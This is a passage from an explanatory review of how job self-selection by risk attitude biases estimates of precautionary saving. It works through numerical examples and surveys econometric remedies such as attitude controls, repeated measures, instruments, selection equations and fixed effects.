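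The two-job example shows what these models could achieve. Workers in both jobs save €500, so a simple comparison finds no effect of risk. But saving in that example is aV/4, where a is risk aversion and V is the variance of income, so a is four times saving divided by V. This gives the correct values of a, 0.08 in the stable job and 0.02 in the risky one. From these, the economist can calculate that random assignment would produce a €937.50 gap in saving between the jobs.

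The calculation assumes that all saving is precautionary. If everyone instead had a risk aversion of 0.02, and workers in the stable job saved €125 against risk and €375 for a new roof, the savings data would look the same. Job choice helps to tell the two cases apart, because workers with a risk aversion of 0.02 need a premium of only €375 and should all have taken the risky job, which pays €1,000 more. Those who stayed in the stable job are either cautious or have some other reason, so deciding which case is right depends on how important the other reasons are.

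### How much people care about things other than risk

Barth, Shore and Jensen (2017), in *Identifying idiosyncratic career taste and skill with income risk*, estimated this from the careers of American men. In their model, each career has a value to each person, measured in the logarithm of pay:

value = usual pay + fit − ½ × (relative risk aversion) × (variance of income)

Fit covers skill, which raises what a person earns in the career, and taste, which is how much they enjoy it compared with other careers. People choose the career with the highest value and stay in it. If fit were the same in every career, the most risk-tolerant people would hold all the riskiest careers. The further actual choices are from this perfect sorting, the more fit must matter.

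The model measures the spread of fit with a single number, b. If a risky career has a variance that is higher by D than a safe one, then

odds of choosing the risky career = (odds for a risk-neutral person) × e^(−ρD/(2b))

where ρ is relative risk aversion. When b is large, the exponent is close to zero and cautious people choose almost the same careers as bold ones. When b is small, even modest differences in risk aversion separate people into different careers.

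The data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the American survey that Carroll and Samwick used. In 1996 it asked people whether they would take a new job with an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by a third. Interviewers then varied the size of the possible loss, and the answers placed each person in one of four groups. Barth and colleagues matched these groups to the volatility of 1,490 men's earnings between 1991 and 1996, counting only lasting changes in pay.

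Most of the men faced almost the same income risk. For six in ten, the yearly standard deviation of lasting changes in log pay was between 0.173 and 0.182. The least and most risk-averse men differed mainly in how many were among the tenth with the most volatile incomes, which included 16.5 percent of the least risk-averse group and 7.5 percent of the most risk-averse.

Across all the men, risk aversion explained at most 0.6 percent of the variation in volatility, about as little as in the German surveys. Barth and colleagues allow for noise in the answers using an earlier estimate by Miles Kimball, Claudia Sahm and Matthew Shapiro, which implies that only about 31 percent of the variation in answers to such questions reflects lasting differences between people.

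Even after this correction, Barth and colleagues estimate b at 0.65, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.28 to 2.75. At 0.65, a career that fits one standard deviation worse is as bad as losing more than half of one's pay, and at the bottom of the interval it is as bad as losing about 30 percent.

We can use b to estimate the bias in a study of saving. Suppose half of the men have a relative risk aversion of 2 and half have 8. One career in ten is risky, with a standard deviation of 0.345 (the 95th percentile in the data), and the rest have a standard deviation of 0.18. If b is 0.65, 11.8 percent of the less risk-averse men and 8.2 percent of the more risk-averse men hold a risky career. If saving is also proportional to risk aversion times variance, as in the two-year model, comparing saving in the two careers would understate the effect of risk on the average man's saving by about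 15 percent. At the two ends of the confidence interval for b, the understatement would be 4 and 34 percent.

The American data are compatible with the estimate of 8 percent from German employees, the estimate of 30 percent from China, and no sorting at all. When Barth and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 resampled versions of the data to allow for uncertainty in the volatility estimates, the typical estimate of b rose to about 3. Without controls, some versions gave a negative b, which would mean that cautious men chose riskier careers.

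Sorting also affects wealth inequality. In the two-job example, everyone saves €500 when workers choose their jobs, but savings range from €125 to €2,000 when the state assigns jobs at random, because some cautious workers end up in the risky job. A model that gives people different attitudes to risk but distributes income risk at random would therefore exaggerate the differences in precautionary saving. Sorting as weak as in the American data would reduce these differences only a little. Barth and colleagues calculate that the men in their sample would give up 14 percent of their income on average to eliminate income risk, and that perfect sorting would cut this to 6.7 percent.

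### Taste or skill

A risk-averse person in a risky career must be getting something in return for the risk. If they are unusually good at the work, their pay will reflect it, but if they love the work, their pay may be no higher than anyone else's. Barth and colleagues use this difference to separate skill from taste. They regress log pay on income risk, risk aversion and the product of the two. The coefficient on the product, written as ½ × (risk aversion) × (variance), should be 1 if workers' fit with their jobs is all skill and 0 if it is all taste.

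The estimates were 0.14, 0.20 and 0.26, depending on the controls, and only the last was significantly different from zero. In the example above, a man with a risk aversion of 8 needs 0.26 more in log pay than a man with a risk aversion of 2 to accept the risky career. The estimates imply that only 0.04 to 0.07 of this comes as higher pay. Most of the rest would have to come from enjoyment. Barth and colleagues conclude that skill accounts for at most half of the variation in fit.

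Studies of saving are more reliable when taste and skill influence job choice. A cautious man who becomes an actor because he loves the theatre faces the full risk of an actor's income and has good reason to save against it. The more such people there are, the more closely workers in risky careers resemble the rest of the population in their risk preferences. But skill also raises permanent income, and a researcher who measures permanent income badly may mistake a successful actor's savings for precautionary saving.

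Barth and colleagues also use the model to calculate that if a government tried to move people between careers by raising lifetime pay by 10 percent in one career out of ten, only 1.6 percent of the people in the other careers would switch.

### Does the risk belong to the job or the person?

Barth and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a strong assumption, that risk aversion is a trait of the person and income risk is a trait of the job. Under this assumption, anyone who took a given man's career would face the same income risk.

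The assumption fails if some people have steady incomes wherever they work. Barth and colleagues give the example of conscientious workers, who may have less income risk in any career. If conscientious people also tend to be cautious, the data will show cautious men with steady incomes even if nobody chose a career for its safety. The model would attribute this pattern to sorting, and its estimate of b would be too low.

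A similar problem arises if cautious people have different tastes, because the model requires risk aversion to be unrelated to how much people value the other features of risky and safe careers. Someone who dislikes financial risk may also like regular hours and quiet offices, which are probably more common in the civil service than in trading. They would choose the stable job even if it were no safer. A researcher studying saving would still have a sorted sample, but the pay premium needed to move such people into risky jobs would be a poor measure of their dislike of risk.

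The model also has only one period, in which people spend everything they earn, so it can't be used to estimate precautionary saving directly. Savings make income risk less painful, so the model may exaggerate how much risk hurts people and therefore the amount of fit needed to explain weak sorting. But lasting changes in pay accumulate. After ten years with a yearly standard deviation of 0.18, the variance of log pay is ten times the one-year figure that the model uses. On balance, a single year probably understates the risk of a whole career, in which case fit must matter even more than Barth and colleagues estimate.

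### Inferring risk aversion from investments

The amount a household invests in shares partly reveals its attitude to risk. Someone whose pay is uncertain already bears a lot of risk, so theory predicts they will invest more cautiously than a civil servant with the same preferences and wealth. If they don't, they may be less risk averse than the civil servant.

Calvet, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences*, applied this reasoning to Swedish administrative records, which list every resident's income, assets and debts. From 1999 to 2007, they followed 298,646 households aged 40 to 60 that held some risky assets outside their pensions. Within each level of education, they ranked sectors of employment by how much incomes varied and divided them into three levels of risk.

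Calvet and colleagues' model allows three preferences to vary independently: risk aversion, impatience, and willingness to shift spending from one year to another in response to returns. Constant relative risk aversion would tie risk aversion to the willingness to shift spending. They sorted similar households into 4,264 groups and tried 2,760 combinations of the three preferences for each group. They kept the combination that best reproduced the group's wealth and the share of it in risky assets in each year from 2000 to 2007.

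| Income risk in the sector | Wealth, in years of income | Share of wealth in risky assets |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.47 | 68% |
| Medium | 4.69 | 67% |
| High | 5.46 | 67% |

Households in risky sectors hold more wealth, as precautionary saving would predict. This measure of wealth excludes private businesses, so the business capital that distorted American estimates does not directly inflate it. But households in risky sectors take almost as much investment risk as those in safe ones. When Calvet and colleagues compared households with the same ratio of wealth to income, those with riskier incomes held slightly more in risky assets.

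The model can explain this only if people in risky sectors are less risk averse. In the May 2025 revision, relative risk aversion averages 7.74. Among households with the same education, it is about 0.4 lower when the standard deviation of income is 0.05 higher. Calvet and colleagues interpret this as risk-tolerant people selecting risky occupations. The difference is precisely estimated but small. If precautionary saving is proportional to risk aversion, someone in the riskier sector would save about 5 percent less than someone from the safer sector who faced the same risk.

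This evidence of sorting is indirect, because anything that leads people with risky incomes to hold more risky assets than the model predicts will look like low risk aversion. Optimism about the stock market would have this effect, and so would home ownership, since Calvet and colleagues count housing as a risky asset and families choose a home partly for the space they need. Sectors also differ mostly in temporary swings in income, which households can absorb fairly easily with savings, so even a cautious person has little reason to avoid the riskier sectors.

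Sorting may also be stronger in this sample than is typical, because the sample leaves out households that moved to a sector with a different level of income risk. The households that remain may be the best matched to their jobs.

Estimated average risk aversion rose from 5.24 in the June 2021 version of the paper to 7.74 in the 2025 revision, and the standard deviation across households rose from 0.47 to 0.97. The article was published in the Journal of Finance in 2026. Estimates of this kind depend on many modelling choices, so the ranking of households by risk aversion is probably more reliable than the estimated levels.

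Swedish households with high wealth relative to their income in 1999 have lower estimated risk aversion, with a correlation of −0.55. Bartzsch also found that risk-averse households hold less wealth, but the Swedish correlation is partly built into the method. The model predicts that wealthier households hold a smaller share of risky assets, so when their actual share is larger than predicted, their estimated risk aversion is lower. Using these estimates as a control in a wealth regression would be circular, because they are calculated from wealth.

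German evidence gives less support to sorting. *Labor income risk and households' risky asset holdings* uses the same household survey as several earlier studies and measures how much each household's income varied over five years. Households with more variable incomes were less likely to own risky assets, as the theory predicts for people with the same preferences. The relationship disappeared when the study controlled for differences between households and for people's satisfaction with and worries about their finances.

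If risk-tolerant households chose both volatile incomes and shares, the simple comparison would understate how much income risk deters households from buying shares. Controlling for lasting differences between households should then make the estimated effect larger, but it became smaller. However, worry about money is one way income risk has this effect, so controlling for worry may remove part of what the study is meant to measure.

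### When a risky job is an investment in a career

All of these methods treat a person who takes a risky job for modest pay as someone who doesn't mind risk much. Lukyanov, Popov and Lashkery (2026) describe another motive in *Self-Employment as a Career Investment*. A software developer may take on an independent project because future employers will see its success, whereas they can't tell what an employee contributed to a team.

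In their model, all workers have a relative risk aversion of ½ but differ in ability, which only they know. In each of two periods, a worker chooses between a job with a fixed wage and a project that pays either a set amount or nothing. More able workers are more likely to succeed at the project. Employers can't observe ability, so they pay the average productivity of the people who apply. Everyone can see whether a worker's first project succeeded.

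Suppose a successful project pays €100,000. If workers cared only about their current income, those with less than a 50 percent chance of success would take the job, and the wage would be €25,000. If they also gave next period's income a third of the weight of this period's, only those with less than about a 24 percent chance would take the job, and the wage would fall to about €12,000. In the second period, employers would offer about €52,000 to workers whose project succeeded and €42,000 to those whose project failed. Employers would still treat failure as a sign of lower ability, but they would know that the least able workers never tried a project.

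The worker with a 24 percent chance of success is indifferent between the job and the project. If only current income mattered, this worker would prefer any wage above about €5,800 to the project, but the worker turns down anything below €12,000 because the project also provides a record. An economist who ignored the record would infer from this choice that the worker's relative risk aversion is about 0.33, when it is 0.5.

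Wages can be misleading in a similar way. A worker with a 20 percent chance of success expects €20,000 from a project but would accept €4,000 for certain instead, a risk premium of €16,000. When workers start to care about their future careers, the abler applicants leave to build a record, and the wage falls from €25,000, which is more than this worker expects to earn alone, to €12,000, which is €8,000 less. An economist might interpret the €8,000 as what the worker pays for security, even though the worker's demand for security has not changed.

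Lukyanov and colleagues prove their results only when next period's income has at most a third of the weight of this period's, and their paper is purely theoretical. The model also assumes that employees can't produce the same evidence of their ability, which is less true of a developer who publishes code in the evenings. It isn't clear how much employers value such evidence in practice. Lukyanov and colleagues cite one study in which self-employed applicants received fewer responses from employers, and another in which successful former founders could receive fewer callbacks than failed ones.

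In this model, people who become self-employed to build a record are as risk averse as employees, so including them in a study of saving makes the self-employed a better guide to how the average worker would respond to risk. But many of them expect to return to a job soon, whatever happens to the project. Their income is risky now but much safer later, so they need a smaller reserve than someone who plans to stay self-employed. If a survey records only their current occupation, a researcher would see risky jobs and low savings, and could easily mistake them for people who don't mind risk.

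## Ways to control for job choice in a regression

Models of job choice need strong assumptions about how people weigh pay, risk and enjoyment. Most researchers who worry about self-selection therefore regress saving on job risk and try to remove the effect of job choice. They can add a measure of risk attitudes, follow the same people over time, or study workers whose job or job risk changed for reasons outside their control.

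The two-job example shows what each method gets right. Suppose there are 100 cautious and 100 bold workers, and 20 of each type hold the job they would not choose, perhaps because of where they live or what work their parents did.

| | Stable job | Risky job |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious workers | 80 people saving €500 | 20 people saving €2,000 |
| Bold workers | 20 people saving €125 | 80 people saving €500 |
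| Average saving | €425 | €800 |

The observed gap in saving is €375, but the true average effect is still €937.50, because the risky job raises a cautious worker's saving by €1,500 and a bold worker's by €375. The naive comparison therefore understates the effect by €562.50, or 60 percent.

### Controlling for risk attitudes

A researcher who knew every worker's type could compare workers of the same type in risky and stable jobs. The gap is €1,500 for cautious workers and €375 for bold ones, an average of €937.50. This is the most common remedy because it requires only a good measure of risk attitudes in addition to the usual survey data.

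Controlling for attitude assumes that people with the same attitude hold different jobs for reasons unrelated to saving. Suppose the 20 cautious workers in the risky job are there because they inherited family shops, and each keeps an extra €500 for repairs. The gap among cautious workers would then be €2,000, and the estimate would rise to €1,187.50, even though the researcher had controlled for attitude perfectly.

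The control can also give the wrong average effect. A regression that assumes the same effect for everyone gives more weight to the type that is more evenly divided between the jobs. If 40 percent of bold workers held the stable job but only 5 percent of cautious workers held the risky one, a regression with a perfect control would give an estimate of about €561, because most of the useful comparisons would be between bold workers. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the effect separately for each type and then averaging the estimates.

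The method also needs enough people whose job doesn't match their type. In the example, the correlation between type and job is 0.6, which makes the standard error about 25 percent larger than if the two were unrelated. If only 5 percent of each type were in a mismatched job, it would be 2.3 times as large as if type and job were unrelated.

If workers sort perfectly by type, no control works, because nobody of the same type holds the other job. Type and job are then the same variable, and a statistics program would drop one of them. A noisy control, in which some workers' types are recorded wrongly, hides this problem because the program runs normally. It would estimate an effect of zero, since everyone saves €500.

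### How noisy the answers are

Suppose the survey asks a yes-or-no question about caution and the answer is correct for three workers in four. Of the 100 workers recorded as cautious, 25 are really bold, and most of those are in the risky job. The gap in saving between the two jobs is about €672 among workers recorded as cautious and about €276 among the 100 recorded as bold. The average is €474, so controlling for the answer removes less than a fifth of the bias.

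Many measures of risk preference are no better than an answer that is right three times in four. Researchers usually judge a measure by its reliability, the share of the differences between people's answers that reflects lasting differences rather than random error. They estimate it by asking the same people again later. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined retests of 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents, using a model that separates random error from real changes in attitudes over time.

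Self-ratings, such as the German question on willingness to take risks, had an average reliability of 0.61. Self-ratings about risks at work, which seem the natural choice for a study of jobs, were the least reliable type, at 0.52. Behavioural tasks such as lottery choices averaged only 0.25. Combining many measures is much more reliable. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking* reports that a general factor extracted from 39 measures had a six-month retest reliability of 0.85 among 109 people.

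If there are two equally common types and mistakes are independent, a yes-or-no answer that is right 75% of the time has a reliability of 0.25. The next table shows the other figures converted in the same way.

| Kind of measure | Reliability | Share of workers classified correctly | Estimated gap | Share of bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural task | 0.25 | 75% | €474 | 18% |
| Self-rating about work | 0.52 | 86% | €604 | 41% |
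| Average self-rating | 0.61 | 89% | €655 | 50% |
| Factor from 39 measures | 0.85 | 96% | €813 | 78% |
| Perfect measure | 1 | 100% | €937.50 | 100% |

Even a fairly good survey question thus leaves half of the bias in place. Interviewing more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to €937.50. Asking the same people several times and averaging their answers does reduce the bias. If attitudes stay the same, the average of four self-ratings would have a reliability of about 0.86, almost the same as the factor from 39 measures.

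A reliable question may still measure the wrong trait. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-ratings and behavioural tasks correlated at only about 0.1 or less, and that low reliability explained very little of the disagreement. Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020) found in a representative Dutch panel that laboratory measures of risk attitude predicted other financial choices in the laboratory but not the risks people took in their finances, health or employment. If a lottery task doesn't predict who takes a risky job, controlling for it will remove hardly any selection bias.

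Self-ratings are probably the better control, because they also pick up prudence and, as Schneider and Sutter found, temperance (a preference for not facing two independent risks at once). This makes it harder to tell which trait matters, but it helps a researcher who only wants to remove the effect of job choice, since people might sort on any of these traits.

Researchers with room for lottery questions in their survey can also reduce noise by asking respondents how much a lottery is worth to them instead of which of two lotteries they prefer. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) found that the two measures were highly correlated, but valuations appeared to measure risk preferences more precisely.

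### When the estimate barely moves

Researchers often add a control for risk attitude, see that the estimate hardly changes, and conclude that selection is unimportant. In the example, they would see the gap rise from €375 to €474, but most of the selection bias would remain.

*Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) explains why it is better to make the attitude the outcome and test whether job risk predicts it. Noise in an outcome makes an estimate less precise but does much less to hide a relationship. In the example, 65 of the 100 workers in the stable job are recorded as cautious, compared with 35 of the 100 in the risky job. That difference is more than four standard errors from zero, so the researcher would have little doubt that workers had sorted.

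Bartzsch found that controlling for risk aversion lowered the precautionary share by about 1.7 percentage points. Noise in the answers to the German risk question made this change look smaller, but it is unlikely to have reversed its direction. If the question is about as reliable as the average self-rating, a perfect measure of the same trait would have lowered the share by roughly 2.8 points.

### Asking the same question twice

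Two noisy answers from the same person can help correct for the noise if their errors are unrelated. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed a method based on this idea, using repeated paid surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for noise.

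The method treats the second answer as an instrument for the first. The researcher predicts the first answer from the second and the other variables in the regression, then uses the prediction in place of the first answer in the saving regression. Random mistakes in the first answer drop out because they are unrelated to the second. Gillen and colleagues also do the reverse, using the first answer to predict the second, and combine both versions in one regression. This uses all the information and avoids an arbitrary choice of which answer to use as the instrument.

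In the example, two yes-or-no answers that are each right three times in four, with independent mistakes, are enough to recover the full €937.50. The regression would also give an estimate that cautious workers save €1,875 more than bold ones in the same job. That is twice the true difference, because mistakes on a yes-or-no question do not average out to zero for each type. This error doesn't matter to a researcher interested only in the effect of the job.

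The result holds only if the mistakes in the two answers are independent. If half the respondents remember their first answer and repeat it, the estimate falls to about €543. Separate interviews some months apart are therefore better than two questions in one sitting, although attitudes may change if the gap is too long.

Even if guesses are independent, the repeated-answer method gives the wrong estimate when some people guess more than others. Dohmen and Jagelka, in *Accounting For Individual-Specific Reliability of Self-Assessed Measures of Economic Preferences*, found that the reliability of self-ratings differs between people and that two types of respondent describe the differences reasonably well. Suppose half of the workers always answer correctly and the other half toss a coin each time. Three quarters of the answers are still right, but the repeated-answer method now gives only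 about €595. Anyone whose second answer is wrong must be a guesser, so their first answer is wrong half the time, compared with one time in six among people whose second answer is right.

The usual corrections for a misrecorded yes-or-no variable assume that the error rate is the same at every value of the instrument. *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables* (Haider and Stephens, 2020) shows that routine data often violate this assumption and offers an estimator that allows the error rates to differ.

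Correcting for noise in measured attitudes matters only if attitudes are related to both saving and job choice. Kim and Song (2024) show in *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* that the distortion from a single noisy control is the product of how strongly the control predicts the outcome, how strongly it predicts the variable of interest, and how large the error is. They applied their correction to the Caltech data, where students had valued the same lotteries at two different stakes. Men were 13.29 percentage points more likely than women to choose tournament pay before the correction and 13.41 points more likely after it. The valuations barely predicted gender once the regression included performance and the rank students thought they had achieved, so noise in them had little effect on the estimate.

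Attitudes explain less than half a percent of the variation in job risk among ordinary German employees, so correcting for noise would probably make equally little difference for them. Dong and Millimet (2023) argue in *Embrace the Noise* that researchers can sometimes ignore noise in a control, because instrumental variable estimates are biased in finite samples, even though they approach the right answer as the sample grows. A correction is more worthwhile in comparisons of civil servants with the self-employed, where sorting is probably stronger.

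Using several attitude questions causes a further problem if the errors in their answers are correlated. Someone in a good mood, for example, may overstate their boldness about both money and their career in the same interview. Kim and Song show that if one question predicts saving and the other predicts job choice, correcting for each question's errors separately removes none of the resulting bias.

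### Occupation dummies

Another way to control for job choice is to add a dummy for each occupation, a variable that equals 1 for people in that occupation and 0 for everyone else. The regression then compares only people in the same occupation, so differences in average attitudes between, say, teachers and salespeople don't affect the estimates.

Most of the difference in risk disappears too. If the researcher measures income risk by the spread of pay in an occupation, everyone in that occupation has the same value, so no variation remains. In the two-job example, risk differs only between the jobs, so a dummy for the risky job would absorb the whole effect of risk.

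A household-level measure of risk still varies within occupations, but noise makes up a larger share of that variation than of the variation across all households. Suppose that true differences in income risk have a variance of 3 between occupations and 1 within them, and that measurement error adds 4. Without occupation dummies, half of the measured variation is real, so the regression finds half of the true effect. With them, only a fifth of the remaining variation is real, so the estimate falls to a fifth of the true effect, even though nobody in this example chose a job based on their attitude to risk.

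Carroll and Samwick's estimate fell when they controlled for occupation. Noise of this kind, or business capital, is a more likely reason than sorting because, as Bartzsch points out, removing the kind of selection Skinner described should have raised the estimate. A dummy for business owners alone would deal with business capital while keeping the differences in risk between other occupations.

A broader dummy, such as one for a stable income, removes less of the risk but can create a false link between prudence and saving. This may have happened in the earthquake study in Turkey.

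### Instruments for income risk

The usual instruments for income risk (occupation, education and industry) correct for noise in the measure of risk but not for job choice. Suppose that half of the variation in a household measure of risk is error. In the example, an ordinary regression would give an estimate of €2.50 in extra saving for each unit of variance. Using the job as an instrument would remove the noise and double the estimate to €5, but selection bias would still keep it below the true figure of €12.50.

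The usual tests don't detect this. Bartzsch tested whether the instruments gave consistent results and found no sign of a problem with financial wealth. But if cautious people choose certain occupations, degrees and industries, all three kinds of instrument will be biased in the same direction and will still give consistent results. The instruments also predicted permanent income much better than income risk. They explained about 23 percent of the variation in permanent income that the other controls left over, but only 6 to 8 percent of the variation in the measures of risk.

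Li (2025), in *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models*, adds that instruments may not correct for measurement error. They fail if the error is related to the true value, the other variables or the instrument. For example, planned part-time work looks like income risk and is more common in some occupations than others. Li's method calculates how far the estimate could move under different assumptions about such errors, which is more informative than a single corrected figure.

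An instrument for job choice has to move people between jobs for reasons unrelated to their attitudes toward risk. Suppose half the workers live in towns with large government offices, where stable jobs are easier to find.

| | Towns with government offices | Other towns |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious workers who hold the stable job | 90% | 70% |
| Bold workers who hold the stable job | 30% | 10% |
| All workers who hold the risky job | 40% | 60% |
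| Average saving in the stable job | €406.25 | €453.13 |
| Average saving in the risky job | €687.50 | €875 |
| Average saving of all workers | €518.75 | €706.25 |

In the other towns, the share of workers in the risky job is 20 percentage points higher and the average worker saves €187.50 more. Dividing €187.50 by 0.2 gives €937.50, the true average effect of the risky job on savings, without any information about workers' attitudes to risk. Spanish researchers used regional differences in employment protection in a similar way.

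This works because the offices bring equal shares of cautious and bold workers into the stable job. If bold workers worked for themselves wherever they lived, the offices would change only cautious workers' job choices, and the estimate would be €1,500. That is the correct effect for workers whose job choice depends on the offices, but it is too high for the average worker.

The method fails if the towns differ in other ways. Suppose cautious people move to the towns with the offices, so that they make up 60 percent of workers there and 40 percent elsewhere. The estimate would be about €352, barely better than the naive gap of €337.50 in the same population. House prices or local wages may also make saving differ between towns, and the researcher would have to control for them.

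### A selection equation

James Heckman's 1979 method uses the same kind of variable to estimate what people would have saved in the job they did not take. The researcher first estimates how each worker's circumstances, including the type of town, affect the probability of holding the risky job. The researcher uses these estimates to calculate a correction term for each worker, which measures how unusual their unobserved traits are likely to be given the job they hold. For example, someone who seems cautious but took the risky job despite living next to a government office is probably bolder than they seem. The researcher then runs a separate saving regression for each job that includes the correction term.

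In the table, workers in the stable job save more in towns where fewer people hold it (€453.13 against €406.25), because the scarce posts go mostly to cautious people. The correction extends this pattern to the case where everyone holds the stable job and predicts average saving of €312.50. It predicts €1,250 if everyone holds the risky job, so the difference is again €937.50.

How far to extend the pattern depends on the shape we assume it has. The standard method assumes that unobserved traits follow a bell curve, which is untrue when there are only two types of worker. The error doesn't show in the table because the numbers there happen to be symmetrical. If 80 percent of cautious and 20 percent of bold workers held the stable job in the other towns, the selection equation would give about €1,007, while dividing the difference in saving by the difference in job shares would still give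 €937.50.

A program can estimate a selection equation without a variable like the type of town, because assuming a bell curve is enough to calculate the correction term. But the term then depends on the same age, education and family variables as the saving regression, and in practice it is often nearly a linear combination of them. The estimate then relies almost entirely on the assumed curve and can change a lot with small changes in the controls.

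The method's advantage is that it provides estimates for people the offices would not have moved. This matters to a government that wants to know how much today's civil servants would save if it abolished tenure. Joint models also provide such estimates, but with more detailed assumptions about preferences.

### Following people as they change jobs

With repeated interviews of the same people, a researcher can give each person a fixed effect, a separate constant like the one each household had in the German election study. The regression then compares each person's saving in one job with their saving in another. This removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same and adds a constant amount to their saving, including attitudes the survey didn't measure.

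People who never change jobs contribute nothing to the estimate, so it applies only to those who do. If 30 bold and 10 cautious workers moved between the two jobs for outside reasons, the estimate would be about €656, because most of the movers are bold.

Most people also choose when to change jobs. Suppose a trader becomes more cautious after having a child and takes a government post. The trader saves €500 in both jobs because the increase in caution offsets the fall in risk. If all moves were like this, the fixed-effects estimate would be zero, as it was with perfect sorting. Involuntary moves, such as those after a firm closes, are much more informative, but losing a job also uses up savings.

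Wealth data cause further difficulties. By the time of Bartzsch's study, the German household survey had recorded wealth only in 1988 and 2002, so a household's wealth could be compared only across fourteen years. Researchers studying the years in between had to estimate wealth from other answers. Bartzsch reports that Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln estimated it from households' interest and dividends. Wealth also adjusts slowly. A household that needs ten years to build its reserve at a steady pace will have only a fifth of it two years after changing jobs.

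### Assigned jobs and outside shocks

If the state assigned jobs, as in the German and Chinese studies, the researcher needs to know only whose jobs it assigned, provided that it did not sort people by attitude to risk and few have changed jobs since. Comparing assigned workers with those who chose their jobs shows how much selection matters. Bartzsch reports that Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln put the precautionary share of West German financial wealth at 12.9 percent, and at 22.1 percent without self-selection. However, few countries have assigned jobs on this scale.

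An outside shock, such as a wave of layoffs, can be used only if workers did not foresee it and there is a comparison group whose saving would have followed the same path without it. As with the German election, the estimate describes only the people in the affected jobs. If the variance of income in the risky job rose by 50, workers in that job would save €400 more on average, now that a fifth of them are cautious. If everyone faced the same rise in risk, the average increase across all workers would be €625.

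The €400 estimate is correct for people in the risky job. A government would need it if it planned to change conditions in that job, but would need the €625 if it planned to remove job security from everyone.

### Choosing a remedy and reporting it

| Research question | Suitable remedy | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| How much would the average worker save against a given risk? | Assigned jobs, or repeated attitude measures used as a control | Too few people in the "wrong" job |
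| How do people in a risky job respond when it gets riskier? | Outside shock | Comparison group on a different path |
| How does moving to a riskier job change a person's saving? | Fixed effects, with moves people did not choose | Attitudes that change along with the job |
| How much would people save if more stable jobs were available? | Instrument for job choice | Cautious people moving to where the jobs are |
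| How much would civil servants save without tenure? | Selection equation or joint model | Assumed shape of preferences |
| How much does sorting hide? | Assigned workers compared with those who chose | Other differences between the groups |

Whichever remedy an author uses, readers need some further results to judge it:

- The number of people with each attitude in each kind of job. If there are very few cautious people in risky jobs, the estimate depends on them, and the author should explain how they got there.
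- A regression with the attitude as the outcome and job risk as the explanatory variable, which shows how strongly people have sorted even when the answers are noisy.
- The reliability of the attitude measure and when people answered it. If there is no retest, the author can show how the estimate would change at reliabilities of, say, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.
- The effect of risk for cautious and bold people separately, since a single average can hide a fourfold difference.
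- Estimates with and without business owners, and with and without occupation dummies, together with the share of the variation in risk that remains after adding the dummies.
- For an instrument, how strongly it predicts job choice or income risk, and whether it also predicts attitudes.
- A standard error for the change in the estimate when the author adds the remedy. Two estimates from overlapping samples can look very different when the change is well within the range of chance, as it was in the Chinese data.
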